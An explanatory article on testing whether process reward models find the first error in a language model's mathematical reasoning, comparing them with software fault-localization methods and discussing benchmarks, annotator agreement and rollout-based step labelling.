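# Testing whether process reward models find the first error in a chain of reasoning

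## What process reward models and fault localization tools do

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually a large language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Researchers read each score as the chance that the step, or the solution so far, is correct. An outcome reward model, the older design, gives the whole solution a single score. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two designs on grade-school word problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI then trained a PRM on harder, competition-style mathematics with far more human feedback.

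Because a PRM scores each step separately, people often say it shows where reasoning first goes wrong. Automated fault localization does a similar task in software, ranking the lines of a faulty program by how likely each one is to contain the bug. Engineers have spent about two decades testing whether these rankings are accurate and whether they help anyone. That experience can guide tests of PRMs, provided one is clear about what each tool computes and how the two tasks differ.

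### A solution with one false step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,400 traces, which are written solutions split into numbered steps. Experts marked the first error in each trace. The trace below follows one of the benchmark's records, in which a small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°.

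- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: Therefore n = 28.

The right answer is 152. Steps 0 and 1 are sound, and step 2 is the first error because its identity is false. At θ = 30°, the left side is about 0.87 and the right side is about −0.87. Step 2 correctly says in words that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given cos 208° = cos 152°. The later steps follow validly from step 2. Step 3 contains a true equation, and step 4 is a propagated error, meaning it is wrong only because it builds on an earlier wrong step. The experts labelled this trace 2, the index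 of its first error, counting from 0.

### How a PRM turns text into scores

For each step, a PRM computes one number from the prefix, meaning the problem together with the steps up to and including that one. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual form:

r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, …, s_t))

Here x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, and f is a language model with a small scoring layer on top. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

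One run of the model produces all the scores. In the standard layout, a separator such as a blank line follows each step, and the scoring layer produces a number at each separator. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this layout, but its number is the chance that the prefix contains an error, so subtracting it from 1 gives the usual score. The computation runs strictly from left to right, so the score for step 2 depends only on the problem and steps 0, 1 and 2, and rewriting step 4 would not change it. A few designs differ, such as BiPRM, listed in the survey, which adds a second pass from right to left.

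PRM scores after the first incorrect step have no agreed meaning. Suppose a PRM gives the cosine trace the scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.50. The right values for the last two depend on how the training labels are defined. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM to predict whether all the steps so far are correct, so its ideal output for this trace is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Jia and colleagues define their labels the same way, so once a prefix is incorrect, every longer prefix is too. A PRM trained to judge each step on its own merits could reasonably give step 3 a high score. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by supplying labels only up to the first incorrect step.

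Training needs many prefixes with labels, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The usual training loss, which the training procedure tries to make small, is cross-entropy, summed over the steps:

L = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

If step 2 is labelled 0 and the PRM outputs 0.9, that step adds 2.30 to the loss (with natural logarithms). An output of 0.1 adds only 0.11. The labels come from people or from a program. For PRM800K, the dataset released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, human labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model finish the solution several times from each step. They labelled the step according to whether those completions, or rollouts, reached the right answer. Jia and colleagues object that labelling a step by what tends to come after it makes the actual error hard to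 localize.

Researchers can also look for errors without training a PRM, by prompting a general language model to check the trace and identify its first error. They call a model used this way a critic model. Zheng and colleagues show the output of one critic, QwQ-32B-Preview, for the cosine trace. The model went through the steps in order, went back and forth at some length over step 2, tried θ = 30°, got opposite signs, and identified step 2 as the first error.

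### Choosing, rewarding and pointing

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts the uses of reward models into three stages: training, generating an answer, and correcting the answer afterwards. PRMs are used at all three, and each stage has different requirements.

The best-known use of PRMs is choosing among solutions. In best-of-N, a language model writes N candidate solutions to a problem, and the one the PRM scores highest is kept. This requires combining the step scores into one number per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them together, while Wang, Li and colleagues took the lowest one. With 1,860 candidates per problem, Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked correct solutions for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, well ahead of both their outcome reward model and a majority vote. This is weak evidence that the PRM can locate errors, because the combined score doesn't depend on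 which step received which score. For the invented scores above, the product is about 0.056 and the minimum is 0.20. Swapping the scores of steps 1 and 2 would put the low score on a correct step but change neither number, so the PRM would still choose the same solutions.

PRMs can also supply rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Wang, Li and colleagues gave a reward at the end of every step and raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on the MATH benchmark. With an outcome reward model, which rewards only whole solutions, accuracy reached 31.3%, so rewarding each step added 1.7 points.

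That scheme uses the raw scores in training, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that newer PRM benchmarks test whether a PRM can find the first incorrect step. Their method therefore uses the PRM only to find the first error in a failed solution, and it places a reward at the end of the correct steps before that error. In 3,000 failed solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part made up 34% of the steps on average. If the PRM placed the first error in the cosine trace at step 3, training would reward the false identity in step 2.

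Finally, PRMs can be used to point out errors so that a person or a program can fix them. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision "specifies the exact location of any errors that occur". They were describing the feedback used in training, for which this is true almost by definition, since a human labeller has marked the step. Later the same year, Wang, Li and colleagues listed identifying the specific location of errors among the benefits of the PRM itself. That claim is about the trained model, so it needs separate evidence.

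### How software engineers rank suspicious lines

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech mixes up. Under the definitions adopted in *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization* (Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues, 2009), a failure is an event in which a system's behaviour departs from correct behaviour, such as a wrong output. An error is a bad internal state, which may or may not lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of that state; in a program, it is a defect in the code. In the cosine trace, the answer 28 is the failure and the false identity is the fault. So what PRM researchers call the "first error" is closest to what an engineer calls a fault.

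The most studied family of tools is spectrum-based fault localization, which needs a program and a set of tests, some passing and some failing. The tool records which lines each test executes, and this record is called the program spectrum. It then gives every line a suspiciousness score, which is high for lines that run mostly in failing tests, and ranks the lines by score. The programmer checks the list from the top. Tarantula, an early example, originally coloured the code from green for safe to red for dangerous. *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) turned the colours into a ranking to compare Tarantula with other techniques.

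Let F be the number of failing tests and P the number of passing tests, and let f and p be the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute a given line. The Tarantula score of the line is

(f / F) / (f / F + p / P)

The other widely used formula, Ochiai, comes from molecular biology:

f / √(F × (f + p))

A four-line program illustrates both. It takes an angle a in whole degrees (zero or more) and should return the n between 0 and 180 that has the same cosine. Line 3 contains the mistake from the cosine trace, using 180 instead of 360. It should be `n = 360 - n`. Dots mark the lines that each test executes.

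| Line | Code | a = 40 | a = 400 | a = 270 | a = 300 | a = 568 | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `n = a % 360` | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | `if n > 180:` | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | `n = abs(180 - n)` | | | • | • | • | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 4 | `return n` | • | • | • | • | • | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| | Result | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | | |

Line 3 runs in both failing tests and in one of the three passing tests. Its Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and its Ochiai score is 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. The other lines run in every test, so their Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 and their Ochiai score is 2 / √(2 × 5) = 0.63. Both formulas rank the faulty line first.

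The test with a = 270 passes by luck, because the faulty line turns 270 into 90, which is the correct value. Cases like this are common enough in real code that they influenced the formulas. Jones and Harrold designed Tarantula to tolerate a fault that passing tests occasionally execute. Simpler methods that discard every line a passing test executes would rule out line 3 here.

The two formulas can also rank lines differently. Take a program with four failing and four passing tests. Line A runs in one failing test and no passing tests, and line B runs in all four failing tests and one passing test. Tarantula scores A at 1.00 and B at 0.80, while Ochiai scores A at 0.50 and B at 0.89. If the program has only one fault, it must lie on a line that every failing test executes, so Ochiai correctly ranks B higher. Abreu and colleagues found that Ochiai consistently outperformed Tarantula and several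 other formulas on a standard set of small C programs with known faults. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting failures of vision-language-action models, which control robots, still presents Tarantula as a representative formula.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Spectrum-based fault localization | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A program and its tests, at least one of them failing | A problem and one trace |
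| Evidence | Which lines ran in which tests, and the test results | The text of the problem and of the steps so far |
| Score | Suspiciousness of each line | Chance that each step, or the solution so far, is correct |
| Output | A ranked list of lines | A row of scores in step order |

Both tools assign a number to each place where the defect could be, but they base it on almost entirely different evidence. Tarantula ignores the wording of line 3, so the score would stay at 0.75 if that line were replaced with any other code that left the dots and the test results unchanged. A PRM bases its scores only on the wording of the reasoning. One field can therefore borrow little from the other besides evaluation methods, and even those need adjusting for several reasons.

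Reasoning traces are short, averaging between 5.1 and 8.9 steps in ProcessBench, depending on where the problems come from. The programs in Abreu and colleagues' benchmark had between 20 and 777 blocks of code. For the largest program, a ranking that rules out 80% of the blocks leaves about 155 to inspect, which is still a useful saving. In a five-step trace, ruling out 80% leaves one step, but ruling out much less hardly helps, because a person can read all five. A blind guess among five steps is right one time in five. With so few candidates, a poor method can look good on two measures engineers often report, which are whether the fault is among the N most suspicious lines (Top-N) and what share of the code a programmer must inspect to reach it (the EXAM score).

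The steps in a trace also have a fixed order. Each appears once, after the steps it builds on, so it makes sense to ask which error came first. A line of code may run a thousand times in a loop or not at all, and a suspiciousness ranking does not identify which error came first. Order gives PRMs useful information, but it also creates a problem that the ranking formulas were not designed to handle, because a low score at step 4 may only reflect an error at step 2.

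A trace also has no test suite. It amounts to a single run in which every step "executes", so the formulas have no other run to compare it with. With only the test a = 568 from the table above, all four lines tie under both formulas. Tarantula gives each line 1 / (0 + 1) = 1, because Jones and Harrold count a fraction with a zero denominator as zero, and Ochiai gives each line 1 / √(1 × 1) = 1.

Researchers have to build a spectrum for a language model from additional runs. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) does this for teams of AI agents, which are programs that act on their own through several steps. It repeats a failed task several times and has a language model convert each log into a common format of agent, action and resulting state, because two runs of the same task rarely contain the same text. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) scores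 agents' actions with a formula modelled on Ochiai. It also inspects successful runs, since an agent may make an error and then recover from it.

Lastly, the trace may contain no error. Spectrum-based tools begin with a failing test, and Abreu and colleagues say that error detection is a prerequisite for their technique. With no failing tests, every Tarantula score is zero. A method for checking traces may be given one without an error, so it must be able to return "none", which ProcessBench records as −1 and which is correct for 1,179 of its 3,400 traces. A correct final answer doesn't reliably indicate an error-free trace, because models sometimes get the right result by bad reasoning, much as the faulty program does at 270. Zheng and colleagues report that, among solutions with correct final answers, experts found faulty steps in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH,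 the set with the highest share.

### Detection, localization and usefulness for repair

"The PRM finds the error" can mean three things. Detection means correctly classifying whether a trace contains an error. Localization means identifying the step with the first error. Usefulness for repair means that someone who is shown the identified step fixes the solution more often, or faster, than someone who is not.

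The cosine trace shows that an error can be detected without being located. The answer 28 must be wrong, because the cosine of 208° is negative and the cosine of 28° is positive. This one-line check proves that the trace contains an error, but it doesn't show which of the five steps introduced it. Correctly identifying step 2 as the source would also establish that the trace is flawed.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports similar results for AI agents. Its strongest model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that one early mistake may set off a cascade of later ones that hides the root cause. But part of the gap may arise because finding the first error takes several correct judgements in a row. To place the first error at step 2, a checker that judges steps one by one must be right about steps 0, 1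 and 2. If each judgement were independently right 81.6% of the time, all three would be right in about 54% of cases.

The cascade is still a difficulty. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step where the error becomes visible. A step can look acceptable given everything before it, and only later steps show that it was wrong. A checker that works forward will then flag a later step. Ordinary PRMs have this problem because they score each step without considering later ones. The cosine trace is an easier case, since trying a single angle refutes step 2 without any later steps. The same distinction arises in operating AI agents. In an example from *Agent System Operations* (2026), a changed data format in one agent makes two other agents fail. Anomaly detection flags several of the agents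 and steps, and root cause localization then has to identify the changed format as the cause.

How well a tool locates an error is a separate question from how much it helps someone repair it. Someone who learns that step 2 is wrong must still find the correct identity, and someone who learns only that 28 is wrong may start over and reach 152 without looking at step 2. Software engineers divide debugging into locating the cause and fixing it, and for years they mostly tested tools on how well they located it. In *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*, de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016) found that user studies were scarce and that industry rarely used the tools. They also cite work by Parnin and Orso showing that developers may not behave as the tools' inventors expected.

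## Defining the first error and labelling it by hand

Testing whether a PRM finds the first error requires deciding which step that is. This is easy for the cosine trace, which has one false identity. It is harder when a solver leaves out a proof, tries an idea and drops it, or makes a false remark that doesn't affect the answer, and researchers treat these cases differently.

### Four definitions applied to one trace

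An invented trace shows how much the definitions can differ. The problem is to find every positive integer n for which 2ⁿ = n² and add up their squares. Only 2 and 4 qualify, so the right answer is 4 + 16 = 20.

- Step 0: Trying n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives n = 2 and n = 4, so these are the only solutions.
- Step 1: Try (2 + 4)² = 36 as the required sum.
- Step 2: The problem asks for the squares first, so drop 36. The square of a sum never equals the sum of the squares.
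- Step 3: 2² + 4² = 4 + 16 = 22.
- Step 4: The answer is 22.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues listed four kinds of error: mathematical errors, such as wrong calculations; logical errors, such as invalid deductions; conceptual errors, such as misapplied concepts; and completeness errors, which are missing conditions or justifications that affect the solution's validity. Step 0 is the first error under the completeness rule because, although its conclusion is true, five trials cannot rule out n = 6 or n = 600. A more lenient expert might accept step 0, since the list is not exhaustive and the guidelines encouraged annotators to use their own expertise.

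Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", which they defined as a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Step 0 passes because it is true. Step 1 is the first error because a solver who keeps 36 as the sum cannot reach 20. The solver undoes it in the next step, but the definition has no exception for mistakes that are later undone.

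In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 solutions to hard physics questions. They define the first error as the earliest step in which the solver commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or earlier reasoning in the trace. A missing proof doesn't count, and neither does an idea that the solver tries and abandons. A false claim counts even if it is irrelevant or the solver later repairs it. Under this rule, step 2 is the first error because its general remark is false, even though the equation (0 + 3)² = 0² + 3² is true. Yeadon and colleagues chose the rule to avoid a second, less reliable judgement about which error caused the wrong answer.

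Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, studied failed runs of AI coding agents and looked for the "earliest decisive error step". A step is decisive if, with all the preceding steps unchanged, some replacement for it would turn the failure into a success. In the trace above, the most natural choice is step 3, because correcting its arithmetic produces 20, whereas repairing the proof, the abandoned idea or the false remark would leave the answer at 22. Taken literally, though, the definition is too broad, because replacing step 0 with a complete correct solution would also turn the failure into a success. The annotation guideline narrows it to steps at which the agent has settled on a flawed direction.

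A model that picks step 2 as the first error would therefore be right under only one of the four definitions. Researchers also disagree about what annotators should do when in doubt. Annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of language models' errors on logic puzzles, had to mark an error when reasoning looked insufficiently justified. Yeadon and colleagues told their annotators not to mark a plausible claim as false merely because its justification was incomplete.

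PRM800K, which researchers have used to train several PRMs, follows another rule. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, neutral or negative. Their instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, so a true step can be negative if it contains a calculation that is hard to check. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe neutral as the label for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Step 1 above could be neutral or negative under these descriptions.

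Whether neutral steps count as correct can change which step is the first error. This choice had little effect on the best-of-N results. Counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive lowered the PRM's score from 78.2% to 77.4%. A researcher who looked only at best-of-N could easily overlook the choice.

### How annotators produce the labels

ProcessBench has the most fully documented procedure for mathematics. Zheng and colleagues took grade-school problems from GSM8K and mostly competition problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve language models wrote the solutions. Some models broke their text into many fragments and others into long paragraphs, so the researchers removed all the line breaks and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to divide each solution into steps again.

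The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure of the right approach, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solution to each problem but told them to check the model's solution step by step.

Three experts labelled each trace. If they disagreed, a fourth expert joined, and then a fifth if necessary, until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded any trace on which no three of the five agreed. They also discarded the traces, under 1%, in which the final answer was wrong but the experts had found no error. In all, they discarded about 30% of traces, leaving 3,400.

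Lightman and colleagues gave the PRM800K labellers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one way of solving the problem. Candidates first took a 30-question test, and the project admitted those whose labels matched the researchers' own at least 75% of the time. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped working on a solution once they marked a step negative. PRM800K therefore contains a first-error label for most of its faulty solutions, but each trace was checked less than in ProcessBench.

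An annotator without a reference solution may miss an error in an unfamiliar argument, and one with a reference may mistake an unusual but valid approach for an error. The reference can also be wrong, and an annotator who trusts it will then look for an error in a sound trace. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept.

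*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended first-error labelling to science and logic, with 3,595 traces from 15 language models. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, in the relevant subject if they labelled science problems, and gave a reason for each error they marked. When the three annotators of a trace disagreed, they had two rounds in which to read one another's labels and reasons and revise their own. The researchers kept a trace if at least two of the three then agreed. They discarded about 15% of traces, roughly half the share that Zheng and colleagues did, but they also required less agreement and gave annotators a chance to persuade each other.

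### How often annotators agree

In ProcessBench, experts agreed much less often when a trace contained an error. The table gives the shares of retained traces on which three experts agreed immediately, after a fourth joined, and after a fifth joined.

| Problem set | Traces with an error: first three agreed | Fourth expert needed | Fifth expert needed | Traces without an error: first three agreed |
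|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

The first three experts had the reference solutions but still disagreed on more than half of the erroneous Omni-MATH traces. The table also omits the traces with the worst agreement, because the researchers had discarded them. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of all the retained traces, with and without errors, when each set is weighted by its size. The figure falls to roughly 46% if the discarded 30% are included, since the experts must have disagreed on nearly all of those.

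In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators scored the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Counting labels within one step of each other as a match raised the second figure to 64.3%. The annotators most often discussed abandoned ideas, like step 1 in the invented trace.

For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. On the traces that both the physicists and the models labelled, they agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for steps picked at random. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Some of the disagreement comes from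 ambiguous traces and some from mistakes by the language models, but agreement on the exact step was no better in the pilot, which used only human annotators.

Agreement can be low even on simple mathematics. Uesato and colleagues had two raters check solutions to grade-school problems, using only solutions with correct final answers. For one of their models, at least one rater found an error in 18.0% of solutions, but both did in only 4.8%. For the model with the lowest error rate, the figures were 6.8% and zero. Errors that leave the final answer correct are rare and easy to miss. These figures cover only whether a solution contains an error, and agreement on which step is the first wrong one could not be higher.

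Some published agreement figures are much higher, partly because of how researchers calculate them. Sun and colleagues report that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the retained traces, but they measured agreement after the annotators had read each other's arguments. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, pairs of annotators agreed on 89% to 93% of judgements. That is raw agreement, which can be high by chance if errors are rare. For example, two people who each mark a random 10% of steps as wrong will agree on about 82% of steps.

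Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so it is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang, Xie and Huo report a kappa of 0.78 for two annotators who labelled the decisive step in coding runs averaging about 52 steps. The same formula applied to the 51.4% and 15.1% of Yeadon and colleagues gives about 0.43. (The two values are only roughly comparable, because Yeadon and colleagues calculated chance for uniformly random picks, whereas kappa uses how often each annotator chose each label.)

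Agent runs may be easier to label in this respect, since a failed test gives annotators a definite outcome to trace back from. But Wang, Xie and Huo also selected their runs carefully. They started with 500 and removed those with ambiguous tasks or unfair tests, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 runs in which exactly one test failed, because several failing tests might point to separate mistakes.

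*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports even higher agreement for one of its sets of agent runs. Three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people, of 0.91. Language models had proposed critical steps beforehand, which could have drawn the annotators towards the same answer. The paper reports that how often the proposals matched the final labels varied a good deal between models, and that no single model determined the result. The annotators are therefore unlikely to have simply copied one model, although the proposals may still have had a weaker influence.

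Agreement is only indirect evidence that a label is right, but the decisive-step definition allows a more direct test. Wang, Xie and Huo took 30 of their labelled runs, replaced the marked step with a corrected one, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but it doesn't prove that they were the earliest such steps. An agent also sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any correction, so a comparison with uncorrected restarts would strengthen the result.

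### What disagreement does to a test score

Wrong labels limit the accuracy that a test can measure. Suppose a label is right with probability q, a PRM identifies the right step with probability a, and the PRM rarely picks the same wrong step as the label. The PRM's measured accuracy is then about a × q. If 90% of labels are right, a perfect PRM scores 90%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 72%.

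Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of q. If two annotators are equally reliable and rarely make the same mistake, they agree about q² of the time. Agreement of 51.4% implies that q is about 0.72, and the pilot's 43.4% implies about 0.66. On these assumptions, a perfect PRM would score around 70% on a test that used one annotator's labels.

Labels that three experts agree on should be much more reliable, since three people seldom make the same mistake independently. The experts can still share a bias, for instance if the reference solution leads them all to dismiss the same valid argument. Some traces may also have no single right label. Yeadon and colleagues note that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. If annotators split evenly between two such steps, even a faultless PRM will match the chosen label only half the time.

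The effect is visible in the results of the eight language models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as checkers. Without the reference answer, the models named the exact step in 26.1% of all erroneous traces on average, but in 38.2% of the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed. Those 19 traces were probably easier as well as better labelled, so the labels explain only part of the difference.

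Requiring several experts to agree raises the ceiling, but it also removes the hardest traces from the test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias. Suppose 30% of traces are discarded, further work could settle their correct labels, and a PRM would be right on 60% of the retained traces and 30% of the discarded ones. The benchmark would report 60% accuracy, but accuracy on all traces would be 51%. Discarding probably also removes more traces with errors than without, since the experts disagreed more about traces with errors.

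Publishing a benchmark's discarded traces with all their labels could reduce this problem. Researchers could then check whether a PRM at least flags a step that one of the experts chose, and whether its scores are less decisive on traces that divided the experts, as one would hope.

Labels also depend on how the text is divided into steps. Joining steps 1 and 2 of the cosine trace would leave four steps, with the first error at step 1. Splitting the false identity from its application would make six, and an annotator might be unsure which of two steps to label as the first error. With coarser steps, annotators who disagree about which sentence is wrong can still choose the same step. If the whole solution is one step, everyone who finds an error will label that step.

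Traces in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues average 13.7 steps, more than in any of the four ProcessBench sets, so 60% accuracy on one benchmark is not equivalent to 60% on the other. Sun and colleagues also used a language model to divide the solutions into steps again, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench. This makes the steps more even within each benchmark, but a different model might have placed the boundaries elsewhere, changing some of the labels.

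### Taking the truth from the fix

Software engineers usually locate a fault by comparing the program before and after someone fixed it, rather than by asking annotators. They count the lines that the fix changed as faulty. In the four-line cosine program, the fix changes line 3, so line 3 is labelled as the location of the fault. This method takes little work because projects keep a record of their fixes. Most reasoning traces have no such record, since nobody has corrected them with as few changes as possible.

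The method has trouble with faults of omission, where the program lacks code it needs. Suppose the cosine program consisted only of `n = a % 360` and `return n`, with nothing to handle angles above 180°. Neither line is wrong, and the fix adds two new lines between them. The usual convention is to count the line after the insertion as faulty, here `return n`. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also counts the line before the insertion, provided both lines are in the same scope as the new code, on the grounds that both identify the same gap.

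Such faults are common. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques*, cite figures showing that 30% of fixes for real bugs only add code. The completeness errors in ProcessBench raise the same difficulty. Step 0 of the invented trace lacks an argument for n above 5, which the solver could have supplied there or later. An annotator who marks step 0 follows a convention much like the engineers' rule about the next line.

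A bug may also have valid fixes in different places. In the cosine program, a programmer could leave the faulty line 3 unchanged and add `n = 180 - n` directly after it, inside the same branch. For a = 568, line 3 would give 28 and the new line would change it to 152, which is correct. The usual convention would then put the fault at line 4, `return n`, although that line is correct.

Pearson and colleagues describe a real case in which the programmer left out a condition that could have gone in any of three places. For every omission fault in their study, they identified by hand every place the missing code could go and gave a tool credit for naming any of them. Researchers could do the same for traces with two defensible first errors.

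Finally, 76% of fixes involve more than one statement, according to figures cited by Pearson and colleagues. Because it is then unclear how much of the fault a tool has to find, they scored each tool in three ways, requiring it to locate any one of the faulty statements, half of them, or all of them. PRM benchmarks avoid this problem by scoring only the first error. This also leaves out any second, independent mistake in the same trace, even though someone who wants a correct solution must fix that too.

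Researchers use the changed lines for more than scoring. *Automated Program Repair* (2024) points out that many repair tools receive the location of the human fix and work only on or around it. Their results therefore don't show whether the tools could have found the fault unaided.

### Whether professionals agree on where a bug is

The lines a programmer changes to fix a bug are not necessarily the lines that explain it. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (2017), Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues studied where professionals think a bug is located. They gave eleven professional software engineers and one researcher 27 real bugs from `find` and `grep`, two widely used programs of 17,000 and 19,000 lines. For each bug, participants listed three to five regions of code needed to explain the cause, wrote an explanation, and tried to fix it. The resulting dataset is called DbgBench.

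The participants agreed fairly well. For most bugs, more than 75% of participants independently named the same top location. On average, ten of the twelve gave essentially the same explanation. Agreement was lower on the second and third locations. For the middle half of the bugs, between half and two thirds of participants named the same second location, and between a third and a half named the same third location.

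These figures are far higher than the 43.4% from the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, but the two studies counted agreement differently. If nine of twelve people name a location, both people named it in only 36 of the 66 possible pairs, or 55%. The DbgBench participants could also list several locations, which makes overlap more likely. But they were choosing from thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, so they would almost never have agreed by chance, whereas physicists choosing among ten or so steps sometimes would. The results of Böhme and colleagues are therefore encouraging evidence that experts can agree on the location of an error, at least when they can run the program and watch it fail.

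The participants agreed less on how to fix the bugs. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one correct fix differed in its basic idea from the original developer's. Only 69% of all submitted fixes changed a statement that appeared in the shared explanation of the bug, so a label taken from the fix would often miss the cause the professionals had identified.

For example, a bug in `find` made a search for files less than n days old return files exactly n days old instead. The program reads "-n" twice, and the first reading moves a pointer past the minus sign, so the second starts at "n". Participants identified the line with the first reading as one of the fault locations. The developer's fix leaves that line unchanged and adds two others, one that saves the pointer beforehand and one further down that restores it. Under the usual convention for added code, neither insertion would mark the line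 the participants identified.

A typical explanation in DbgBench covered three or four separate regions of code and about ten statements. Böhme and colleagues published these locations with the explanations so that others can test a tool against everything the participants considered relevant. Lightman and colleagues took a similar but more limited approach in PRM800K. For the questions they used to test labellers, they marked which steps a person could reasonably call incorrect instead of requiring a single answer. A benchmark for first errors could record such a set of acceptable steps for every trace, with the reason for each, and so keep many traces that it would otherwise discard.

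## Inferring the faulty step from repeated runs

Experts can label the few thousand traces in a benchmark, but PRM training uses hundreds of thousands, so researchers often use rollouts to label the steps. This requires a reference answer for each problem, but nobody has to read the steps.

### Labelling a step by where it leads

Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they take the prefix that ends with the step and have a model called the completer finish the solution N times. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. With N = 8, they labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

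The table applies this to the cosine trace, whose right answer is 152. The counts are invented.

| Prefix ends with | Rollouts reaching 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 (sound) | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Step 1 (sound) | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 2 (false identity) | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Step 3 (true equation) | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 4 (n = 28) | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Seven of the rollouts from step 2 carry on from the false identity and get 28. In the eighth, the completer identifies cos 208° as negative, goes back and finds the right identity. That one success makes the hard label for step 2 a 1, so the first step labelled 0 is step 3. A PRM trained on these labels would learn to give the false identity a high score. The soft labels fall sharply at step 2, but someone has to decide how large a fall counts as an error.

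### Finding the first failing prefix with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step of an M-step trace, with N rollouts per step, takes N × M rollouts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce this number with a binary search. They first test the prefix that ends halfway through the solution. If any rollout from it succeeds, they look for the error in the second half. If none does, they look in the first half. They keep halving the remaining part until it is about one step long.

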